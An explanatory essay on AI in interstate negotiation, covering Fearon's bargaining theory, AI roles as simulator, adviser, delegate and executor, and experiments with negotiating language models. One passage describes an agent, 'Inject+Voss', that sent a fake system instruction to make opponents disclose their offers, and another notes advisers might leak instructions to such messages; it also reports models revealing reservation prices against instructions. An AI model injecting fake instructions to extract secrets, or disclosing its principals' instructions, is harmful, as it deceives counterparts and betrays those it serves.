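# Negotiating AI as a tool of coercion, deception and commitment races between states

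## How states bargain and what AI adds

Governments bargain over borders, trade, weapons and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence. No court or police force above them can enforce an agreement, and either side can walk away or fight if it dislikes the terms. Negotiators have begun to use AI. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, summarize and argue, can sift a rival's past statements, guess what it would accept and draft an offer. Other software can carry out a threat or a promise automatically once a condition is met.

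These abilities could help states reach agreements they would otherwise miss. They could also help a state bluff, extract concessions from a rival, or commit to a demand before its rival commits to one. Which of these is more likely depends a good deal on why bargaining between states fails, and political scientists have a fairly well-developed theory of why it does.

### The deal that beats fighting

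Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. Both would therefore have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. So an explanation of a war has to show what kept the governments from reaching a bargain that both preferred to fighting, not just that each expected to gain from the war.

In a simple example, two states, A and B, dispute a strip of territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A has a 60 percent chance of winning. Fighting costs A 10 and B 20, win or lose. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. These are their reservation points, the worst deals they would still accept. Since B must get at least 20, A can get at most 80. Any split that gives A between 50 and 80 is better for both states than fighting, and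 this interval is called the bargaining range. It is 30 wide because fighting would destroy 30 in total, which the states can instead divide between them if they agree.

In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range exists as long as fighting costs anything.

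The proof assumes both states understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Each must value a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for the whole, and the prize must be divisible enough for some split to fall within the bargaining range. Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor, which leaves out leaders misled by their biases and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms. He set the second group aside to find out whether war could still happen without it, not because he thought it unimportant.

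### Why states miss the deal

The first reason bargaining can fail is private information: one side knows things about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other does not. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100. A puts its chance of winning a war at 60 percent, but B, knowing something about its own army that A does not, puts B's chance at 80 percent. Fighting would cost A 10 and B 20, so A expects 50 from a war and B expects 60. Neither will accept less than it expects from fighting, and together they want 110, so no split will satisfy both. Their estimates add up to 140 percent, so at least one of them is wrong, but neither state knows which. The range of splits both would accept seems to vanish whenever the excess over 100 percent (here 40 points) is larger than the combined costs of fighting (here 30).

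Fearon's historical case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia than Russia had about Japan's forces, and it also knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own untested army. Russia saw no reason to concede to a weaker state and made no real compromise on Korea or Manchuria in the exchanges of 1903.

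Ignorance alone does not explain why the two governments fought, though, because they could have talked. If Japan was stronger than Russia thought, it could have said so. The problem, according to Fearon, is that a state with something to gain from looking strong will claim to be strong whether it is or not. In the example, suppose B's true chance of winning is 40 percent but B announces that it is 55. If A believed this, A would expect only 45 − 10 = 35 from a fight and B would expect 35 too, so the bargaining range would shift from 50–80 to 35–65. The most A could ask for would fall by 15 points, and B would give up nothing by making the claim. But A knows that a weak B and a strong B would both make it, so A learns nothing from it. The same problem applies to claims about resolve or about how much a war would hurt.

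Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that binds no one. Fearon showed that in his model, state A makes the same demand whatever state B says (leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random), and the risk of war does not change. Such statements can have more influence when the same states expect many similar disputes and have reputations to protect. They had little influence in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on July 21 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already written to his ambassador in London on July 18 that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

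A state can try to make its claims believable by mobilizing troops, building weapons, signing an alliance, or staking its leader's standing at home on the outcome. Such a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would not want to send it, and signals that meet this condition often raise the danger of war. Japan had the further problem that explaining to Russia how it meant to win would have made winning less likely.

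The second reason deals fail is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the deal and nothing will stop it. This can happen even when neither side hides anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

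The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent if A strikes first and falls to 50 if B does. A now needs more than 60 to leave B alone. B would expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a surprise attack, so it will leave A no more than 70. The range of splits that both would accept has shrunk from 30 points to 10. If the advantage is larger, so that A wins 80 percent of the time when it strikes first and 40 when it strikes second, A needs more than 70 while B will concede less than 60. A split of 65 to 35 would still be better for both than a war in which they attacked at the same moment, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

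Fearon doubted that this extreme case is common. Even the leaders of 1914, who overestimated the advantage of striking first, did not think that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make the other obstacles harder to overcome. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger has a related reason to fight early. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power are the common mechanism behind all these cases.

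Fearon's third reason, which he found less convincing, is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be split. In the example, A would get either 100 or nothing, and neither lies between 50 and 80. Yet states can usually add money or other issues to the deal to compensate the side that goes without, or they can draw lots. A lottery that gives A a 60 percent chance of the prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than fighting for both. Powell used this to argue that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A bargain exists, but if A loses the draw it holds nothing, while a fight is still worth 50 to it, so it has no reason to accept the result.

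Hidden information explains why conflicts start better than why they last, since after a few years of fighting each side knows the other's strength and tactics well. Powell cites counts in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also notes that in purely informational models, a state always prefers to buy off a dissatisfied rival once it knows the price. Britain in 1939, however, became less willing to concede to Hitler as it became surer of what he wanted. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis ended in war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Powell's point seems more important for AI, because a machine that read the other side perfectly would remove hidden information as a cause of war but would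 not solve commitment problems.

### Finding a better deal and claiming more of it

Fearon wrote that states always have reason to look for a peaceful bargain that leaves them better off than war would, and that they also always have reason to do well in the bargaining. People who praise or fear AI in diplomacy often consider only one of these two activities.

Finding a better deal means making the total larger. Avoiding the war between A and B does that by saving 30, and a well-chosen trade can do it too. If A also controls a fishing ground worth 5 to A and 15 to B, A can trade it for 10 more points of the prize, and each side gains 5. Claiming more means moving along the range. When A pushes its share from 55 to 75, A gains 20 and B loses 20, so the total stays the same.

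Knowing an opponent's reservation point can help a state both avoid war and extract concessions. In the version of Fearon's model where A makes one demand and B can only acquiesce or fight, an A that knows everything about B demands exactly 80. B acquiesces and is left with 20, the same value it would have expected from war. A's better information makes the outcome safer, but it also lets A capture the whole saving from avoiding war. B therefore has a strong incentive to hide its reservation point from such an opponent.

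### Coercion

A state can also lower its opponent's reservation point through coercion, which means threatening harm to get a concession. Coercion is called deterrence when it aims to stop the target from doing something, and compellence when it demands that the target do something. If A can credibly threaten to inflict a harm of 30 on B in a fight instead of 20, the least B will accept falls from 20 to 10, and A can ask for 90.

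Threats and promises are hard to make credible. Their credibility is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry them out. A threat also needs assurance, the target's confidence that it will be spared if it complies. People tend to forget assurance, but it can decide whether a threat works. Suppose A demands a concession worth 12 to B and threatens harm worth 30. B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A would carry out the threat, so B's expected loss from refusing is 18. If B sees a 10 percent chance that A will do the harm even if B complies, the expected loss from complying is 12 + 3 = 15, so B complies. If B puts that chance at 30 percent, the expected loss from complying is 12 + 9 = 21, so B does better to refuse, even though A's threat is just as credible as before.

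Carrying out a threat, such as going to war, usually leaves the side that does it worse off too. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems and the people who use them lists the direct losses from doing the harm and the risk of retaliation. Threats are therefore often hard to believe, and a device that removed the temptation to back down would help a state that makes them.

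### Four roles for AI

AI can enter this picture at several points, and they differ mainly in how much a human being still decides.

| Role | What the system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the opponent | Plays the other side, or predicts how it would answer an offer | Whether to believe the prediction, and what to do about it |
| Adviser | Prepares briefs, compares options, drafts offers and treaty text | Which offer to make |
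| Delegate | Negotiates or acts for the state within fixed limits | The limits, in advance |
| Executor of commitments | Carries out a threat or promise when a stated trigger occurs | The trigger and the response, in advance |

A state usually runs a simulator in secret, to uncover private information about where the other side will give way. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes a more cooperative use. Two countries that trusted the same war simulator could let a random draw from its runs decide who gets the territory, instead of fighting over it. The agenda treats both of the problems above, hidden information and credible commitment, as remaining obstacles. Each country would have to give the simulator honest data about its forces, and the loser would have to abide by the draw.

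An AI adviser can help a state find joint gains or claim a larger share of them, depending on what its user asks for. The messages it writes to the other side are still cheap talk, because better wording doesn't make an assurance more binding.

Moving from an AI adviser to an AI delegate is the larger step, because a person no longer reads each message before the rival does. A delegate can search through many more packages of terms than a human team could. Fixed limits on what it can accept can also give its state leverage, since a negotiator with no authority to accept less than 70 is hard to talk down to 60.

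An executor addresses the commitment problem directly, which could be a real gain for promises. Software could release frozen funds on the day that inspectors certify a site as closed, so the inspected state would no longer have to rely on politicians to keep their word. The same mechanism works just as well for threats, and its closest existing examples are automated nuclear launch systems. Domestic law distinguishes between promises and threats in a way that nobody does between states. It enforces contracts, which has made a great deal of trade possible, but, according to the foundation's agenda, it does not normally let someone who makes a threat ask to be jailed for failing to carry it out.

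### What governments use today

The documented uses of AI in diplomacy are mostly advisory. Governments have acknowledged systems that simulate foreign leaders or help people prepare, but people still make the decisions.

The clearest case of a simulator comes from the United States. The Central Intelligence Agency spent two years developing a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a January 2025 New York Times report carried in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The tool adds to the older practice of having teams of analysts combine secret and public material into profiles that predict how a leader will behave. The agency wanted the public to know about it. In *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, Nover quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani,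 calling it an example of an application that the agency could get "out to production" quickly and cheaply, which suggests a working tool rather than a laboratory trial. However, its users are analysts rather than negotiators, and a chatbot can sound like a president without being a good guide to the president's reservation point.

The CIA first used AI for more ordinary work. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a system that thousands of American intelligence analysts used to summarize unclassified and commercially available material and to ask follow-up questions. Officials insisted then that such tools would never replace human analysts. The agency's tone has since become more urgent. In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive."

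Outside government, the best-known tool is the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator, built by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* describes how researchers used AI to extract 20 possible provisions on territory, security, the economy and justice from peace plans published since January 2024. They then asked policy specialists and people close to the negotiations to score each provision for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. One score, from 0 to 10, measures how far the provision satisfies that party, and the other measures how willing the party is to compromise on it. A statistical model corrects for differences between the scorers. As the user drags provisions into a draft agreement, the program shows how each party's score changes relative to a "minimum acceptable threshold," or reservation point,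 below which the party would probably leave the talks. If a draft falls short, the program highlights provisions that might make it acceptable.

This tool for finding a deal is open, so Moscow and Kyiv can try it as easily as Washington can. Its weakness, as Fearon's theory would lead us to expect, is that the thresholds rest on what outside experts believe about each side's limits, and each side has had good reason to mislead them. A government that thought mediators were relying on the scores would have one more reason to appear hard to satisfy.

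Other work in the same CSIS project also uses language models. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* used them to retrieve and summarize documents relevant to a peace agreement, and *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* mentions a model trained on historic peace negotiations. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an Economist article, adds that the data cover 374 peace agreements and that the aim is to support Western diplomats. CSIS offers the simulator to policymakers, but that does not show that any government has used it in a negotiation.

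The best evidence of a serving negotiator saying that AI helps him prepare comes from Russia. On November 27, 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special representative for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI "undoubtedly" helps in preparing for negotiations. ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026) reports the procedure he described. The user loads data into the model and asks what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, then asks how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. Dmitriev added that people must always check the output and that the human role is extremely important.

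Dmitriev's first question is about finding a deal and his second is about claiming more of it, and he said he asked both in one sitting with one tool. It is harder to judge how closely his remarks reflect actual practice. He made them around a Moscow technology conference hosted by Sberbank, a bank that develops its own AI models, and also praised Russian models there. 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), a Ukrainian report, interpreted his remarks as being about a peace deal with Ukraine, though the words it quotes do not name one, and noted that he did not specify which models he used. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) questioned whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, which is American. If Russian drafts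 did pass through a foreign company's system, a rival could gain access to Russia's private information.

Even an AI system that only gives advice can do harm in Fearon's terms. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) argues in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' own biases and hand their assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. In the example above, B could find no deal with A when it wrongly put its chance of victory at 80 percent. An AI system whose advice confirmed that estimate would make the mistake harder for B's leader to correct, even if a human made every decision.

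Nobody yet has good figures on how common these uses of AI are. The AI Negotiation Forum, a network of practitioners and researchers, ran a global survey in October and November 2026 on how AI is entering negotiation and diplomatic work, and plans to discuss the findings in January 2027. There is even less data on delegates and executors, since no government has publicly acknowledged letting an AI system negotiate a treaty with another state on its own authority or relying on a machine to carry out a diplomatic promise.

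## Reading the opponent's limits and taking more of the deal

In the earlier example, A could demand 80 from B because it knew that a fight would cost B 20. Governments rarely know a rival's costs this precisely. Suppose A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely, while B knows its own cost. Everything else stays the same, so A still has a 60 percent chance of winning, expects 50 from a fight, and makes one demand that B must either accept or fight over.

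### What a better estimate is worth

If B's cost is *c*, B expects 40 − *c* from a fight. A demand of *x* leaves B with 100 − *x*, so B accepts whenever *c* is at least *x* − 60. A demand of 60 is safe, because B would accept it whatever its cost. Each point above 60 gives A one more point if B accepts, but it also raises the chance of a fight by 1 in 40. For demands between 60 and 100, A therefore expects

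*x* × (100 − *x*)/40 + 50 × (*x* − 60)/40

The first term is the demand times the chance that B accepts it. The second is the 50 that A expects from a fight times the chance of a fight. The total is highest at *x* = 75. B then fights if its cost is below 15, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. A expects about 65.6 and B about 27.8, and fights destroy the remaining 6.6 on average.

A could have guaranteed peace by asking for 60. It accepts a more than one in three risk of war because the gamble is worth 5.6 points more to it.

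If A learns B's cost exactly, it demands 60 + *c* every time and B accepts. They never fight, but A now expects 80 points and B only 20. Of the 14.4 points A gains, 6.6 come from avoiding wars and 7.8 come out of B's share.

Less precise knowledge has a different effect:

| What A knows about B's cost | Chance of a fight | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0 and 40 | 37.5% | 65.6 | 27.8 |
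| Whether it is above or below 20 | 12.5% | 70.6 | 27.8 |
| Which band of 10 points it falls in | 0% | 75 | 25 |
| The exact figure | 0% | 80 | 20 |

In this example, the fighting stops once A can place B's cost within a 10-point band. A then demands 60, 70, 80 or 90, depending on the band, and B always accepts. Sharpening the estimate further prevents no more wars, so any additional points A gains come from B's share.

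In the second row, B's average payoff is unchanged because a B with a low cost of war gains as much as a B with a high cost loses. When A learns which half of the range B's cost falls in, it demands 65 if the cost is below 20 and 80 if it is above. A B with a cost below 20 then expects 35.6 instead of 30.6, and a B with a cost above 20 gets 20 instead of 25. So a resilient state has some reason to let a rival see roughly how resilient it is, while a vulnerable one has reason to hide its vulnerability.

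When A knows B's cost exactly, even a resilient B stops gaining. If B's cost is 5, it gets 35 whether it fights over a demand of 75 or accepts a demand of 65 that A has fitted to it. If B's cost is 35, it gets 25 when A has to guess but only 5 when A knows, so it would give up as much as 20 points to keep its cost secret. If it succeeds, A goes back to guessing and the risk of war returns. The same motive can lead a state to conceal things from treaty inspectors.

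These figures also depend on A knowing how accurate its estimate is. Suppose an AI system's estimate of B's cost is off by 5 points, too high as often as too low, and A treats it as exact. Whenever the estimate is too high, which is half the time, A asks for more than B will accept and they go to war. A then expects only about 62.5, less than it would get with no estimate. If A allowed for the error and asked for 5 points less, it would expect 75 and there would be no war. A government that buys a more accurate tool but trusts it too much could therefore get less and go to war more often.

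### An informed side that gained nothing

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether a language model bargains better when it knows what the other side wants. A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in value. The researchers gave each agent its own random weights for how much each term mattered. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both.

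The prompt also instructed an informed agent to use the list to demand something in return for whatever the other side badly needed, and to offer just enough for the other side to accept. Each agent's final score runs from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
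| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Having information raised the buyer's score by 0.016, about as much as chance could produce. When the seller had information, the buyer scored higher and the seller scored lower. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, although the seller's loss was small.

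The agents had read each other fairly accurately. Before each offer, the model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers compared what it wrote about the other side with that side's true top five priorities. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 on this measure by the middle of the negotiation. One buyer correctly listed a higher price, a sedan and annual servicing as the seller's main wishes before anyone had made an offer.

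The agents failed to turn this knowledge into trades. When an agent moved toward something the other side wanted, it usually gained little or nothing on its own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got a price within $1,000, on average, of what sellers who kept their preference got. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent named than on how much price mattered to either one.

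Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents fill in a plan before every offer, naming one thing to give and one thing to ask for in return. The plans did not make the deals measurably more efficient, and the share of talks that failed among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 percent. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but they did not build on each other.

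The prompts may explain part of this result. They told the agents to maximize their own scores, but also that making a deal was important and that they should converge on acceptable terms in the later turns. A seller with those instructions and a list of the buyer's wishes could easily treat the list as a guide to closing the sale. The information did help the two sides find better deals, since their combined score rose from 1.096 when neither had it to 1.148 when both did, but it did not reliably help the informed side claim a larger share.

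### Models that beat other models

Other experiments found clear winners. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic bargained with one another. In one game, the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, which left 20 to divide. Each model played 120 rounds in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scores close to the larger GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

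In a second game, one agent proposed how to divide a sum and the other could refuse. If they never agreed, neither got anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83.35 on average when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini.

A model can win such games without estimating its opponent's reservation point. Ríos and colleagues also ran 100 games in which a model bargained against a copy of itself, and the opening offer correlated with the final price at 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude. The opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of five, whatever the item had cost the seller. Opening high may be enough to win against an opponent that anchors on the first offer.

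Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found a more skillful version of the same tactic. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, in which neither side could see the other's reservation price. The best performer opened far above its cost, conceded gradually, and got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Models that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals as buyers.

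A negotiator can gauge how much an opponent would concede by starting with a high demand and lowering it in steps, because opponents who would concede the most tend to settle early and the rest hold out for better terms. A could open by demanding 95 and come down slowly, so that a B with more to fear from war would give in sooner. This only works if a refusal leads to another offer rather than to a fight.

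The best evidence on how far models fall short of ideal play comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that each was equally likely. Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides choose their best moves and update their beliefs correctly after every offer.

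The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the available value before any deduction for delay, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal players would have needed 1.25.

Part of the delay arose because sellers did not test the buyer's demand. An ideal seller opens with terms that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will refuse, so the answer reveals which one it faces. The model sellers opened at 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the 80 that suits high demand and the 40 that suits low demand. If A took a similar shortcut and treated B as an average opponent with a cost of 20, it would demand 80 and have to fight half the time. A's expected result would fall only from 65.6 to 65, so A would have little reason to notice the mistake.

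The buyers in this study had the same reason to hide as B, because a seller who knew that demand was high could charge more. High-demand buyers sometimes imitated low-demand ones, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they would do it most.

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one took more of the gains whether it was buying or selling. GPT-5.2 took 64.8 percent when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52.3 percent when it bought from it. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 percent when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies.

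Patience mattered more than either. Each prompt stated how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. In the OpenAI pairings, buyers got about 67 percent of the gains when they were the more patient side and about 26 percent when the seller was. Liang and Xu attribute 90 percent of the explained variation in their main experiment to patience, but all their factors together explained only about 15 percent of the total variation. The models also left much of this advantage unused. Against a very impatient buyer, an ideal seller would have conceded about 13 percent of the gains, but the models conceded 40 percent.

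Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked at unequal power more directly. Their agents bargained over a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each playing both sides, mostly settled lower, two of them at the seller's minimum. Several model sellers revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

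The researchers then gave either the seller or the buyer a better alternative and less time pressure. In the version with full background information, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whichever side had the upper hand, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. A state that used a model like these to negotiate would get no benefit from a stronger position, and might not find out that it had missed a better deal.

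Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is not enough to establish that. Liang and Xu's results with larger models suggest the opposite.

### What the winning agents did

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of bargaining tactics, a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025. More than 250 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, in more than 180,000 negotiations overall. The chair sale was only about price, but the other two involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding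 on one issue in return for another. The organizers ranked the agents by the value they claimed, the value they created jointly, how quickly they reached a deal, and the impression they left on the other side.

Instructions that stressed warmth led to more deals. Warm agents claimed less than others in the deals they closed, and dominant agents claimed more. But in negotiations with several issues, warm agents still did better overall because they reached agreement more often.

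One entrant told its agent, called "The Art of the Deal", to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), so it also struggled to claim value. The example of A and B shows how this can happen. If A demands 90, it fights three times out of four and expects 60, the same as it would get from the safe demand of 60.

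The overall winner, NegoMate, owed its success to preparation. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, its instructions required the model to write out its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep these notes hidden. No human team could do this so many times. NegoMate earned the most points in negotiations with several issues, and its opponents also rated it highly.

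Another agent, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value. To get its opponents' private information, it sent a message that looked like a system instruction, telling the other agent to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Many opponents complied. When an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated it in the bottom 12 percent of all agents, which kept it from winning overall.

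Of these experiments, this one came closest to the exact reader in the example above. It worked because the target disclosed its limits, so no estimate of the opponent was needed.

### Why the results differ

Cosentino and colleagues' result is compatible with Gemini's success in simple price games because the tasks reward different skills. When two agents bargain over a single price, a high opening and slow concessions can be enough to win. A contract with ten terms also requires an agent to decide what to give up, what to ask for in return, and how each offer sets up the next. Cosentino and colleagues found models weak at this kind of planning.

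The studies also gave their agents different instructions. Cosentino and colleagues urged both of their agents to reach a deal, while many of the MIT entrants spent days refining a strategy for winning. The same small model that did badly for Shah and colleagues negotiated successfully with the right instructions. Comparisons between models given one standard prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what a foreign ministry with time and money could get out of them.

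Training probably matters even more. Most language models learn to be agreeable, which suits an assistant better than a negotiator. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tested small models before and after further training in bargaining. Before the training, buyers opened by offering an average of 95.6 percent of the most they could pay, which left almost no room to bargain. Afterwards they opened at 36.1 percent on average and stopped revealing their private information.

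When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models to imitate successful negotiations, the models roughly doubled their share of the gains but made fewer deals. Further training by trial and error, with rewards, then recovered the deals but lost some of the larger share. A developer can apparently train a model to favor either a larger share or more deals, so the soft bargaining of models not trained to negotiate is a poor guide to how a specialized one would behave.

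Programs that calculate probabilities explicitly already bargain more like A. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in the same trading games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals, which others often rejected, and still got the most. As groups, people and language models did about equally well, though the language models traded more conservatively. A government could have a statistical program choose the demand and a language model write the letter.

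### From shopping to states

A failed sale usually does little harm. In the studies of price bargaining, an agent that walks away gets zero and can start a new game a moment later. But when B refuses A's demand, the two states fight and destroy part of what they were arguing about. An AI delegate that had learned from sales to expect many refusals would take risks that are reasonable when bargaining over a used car but reckless in a crisis, unless its developers set a realistic penalty for refusals.

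The researchers also gave each agent information that governments lack: exactly what every outcome was worth to it. A cabinet may disagree about its own reservation point or change it after a bad week, and then even an AI that could read the cabinet perfectly would find no fixed number. This makes the private information problem harder between states than in a car sale, and it weakens the case for expecting AI to remove it.

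States also deal with the same counterparts for decades, often several at once, while the MIT agents met for single negotiations and could not build a reputation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that one agent trained only in isolated negotiations found far fewer partners once rival agents competed for the same ones, which is another reason to doubt that skills transfer. Warmth may not carry over fully either. Jared Curhan, who helped organize the MIT competition, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that it may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Small states facing large ones are often in this position.

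Some weaknesses seem likely to carry over to diplomacy. An AI adviser that reads a rival's letters and has access to the foreign minister's instructions might disclose those instructions in response to a fake system message, which the minister would not do. Weaker AI delegates could also sign bad deals. In the supply-chain study, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them, while the strongest group never did. A separate program that checks every offer against the state's reservation point would catch most such errors, provided the state can write that point down.

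Commercial models give a rival another way to predict how a state will negotiate, because the rival can buy them too. If A knew which model B used to prepare for or conduct talks, A could run thousands of practice negotiations against the same model to learn how it opens and when and why it concedes. A would learn less if B had written careful instructions or trained its own version. The choice of model would still be worth keeping secret, and a negotiator such as Dmitriev has good reason not to name the one he uses.

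## Bluffing and broken promises

When state A is trying to learn how much a war would hurt state B, B can protect itself by misleading A. AI can help B do this, but it can also help A detect the deception.

### Cheap words and costly signals

Suppose the disputed strip contains a port, and A has to decide whether to demand the port too. A's demand is worth 60 without the port and 80 with it. As before, A has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects 50 from a fight. B is either resilient and would lose 10 from a fight, or vulnerable and would lose 30. A thinks the two are equally likely.

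A resilient B expects 30 from a fight, so it would rather fight than keep the 20 that remains if A takes the port. A vulnerable B expects only 10, so it would give the port up. If A demands the port, it gets 80 half the time and a war worth 50 the other half, or 65 on average. That is more than the safe 60, so A demands the port and risks war.

B could announce that it is resilient. If A believed this, it would leave the port alone and B would keep 40. Being believed would gain a resilient B 10 and a vulnerable B 20, so B would make the announcement either way. The announcement is therefore cheap talk, and A would still put the probability that B is resilient at one half.

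B might mobilize its army instead. If mobilizing costs 5 for both kinds of state, both will be willing to do it, and A again learns nothing. Raising the cost equally for both does not help, because the vulnerable state has more to gain from being believed and would spend more. The signal has to cost the vulnerable state more than it costs the resilient one. Suppose a resilient B with full depots can mobilize for 5, while a vulnerable B would have to spend 25. The resilient B ends up with 35 if it mobilizes and 30 if it stays quiet and has to fight. The vulnerable B ends up with 15 if it mobilizes and 20 if it gives up the port. Only the resilient B mobilizes, so A can tell which kind it faces, and they avoid the war.

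AI may weaken some signals of this kind. A thick technical dossier, or hundreds of consistent answers to a rival's questions, used to be hard to produce unless the facts were true. If AI makes them easy to fake, they will no longer be good evidence that a state is telling the truth. Moving troops and opening a base to foreign inspectors remain difficult, especially for a state with something to hide.

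### Why a mediator cannot make honesty free

A and B might turn to a mediator, perhaps an AI system that both trust. Each side would privately tell the mediator the worst deal it would accept, and the mediator would announce a deal whenever both would accept one. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this cannot work perfectly in general. If taking part is voluntary and nobody outside puts in money, any scheme that gives both sides reason to be honest must miss some deals that would have benefited both.

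They proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. If the price depends on what the seller says the item is worth to it, the seller will exaggerate. The mediator could remove this incentive by charging the buyer the seller's stated valuation and paying the seller the buyer's, so that neither side's statement affects the price it faces. But if the seller values the item at 40 and the buyer values it at 70, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and the mediator must supply the remaining 30, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

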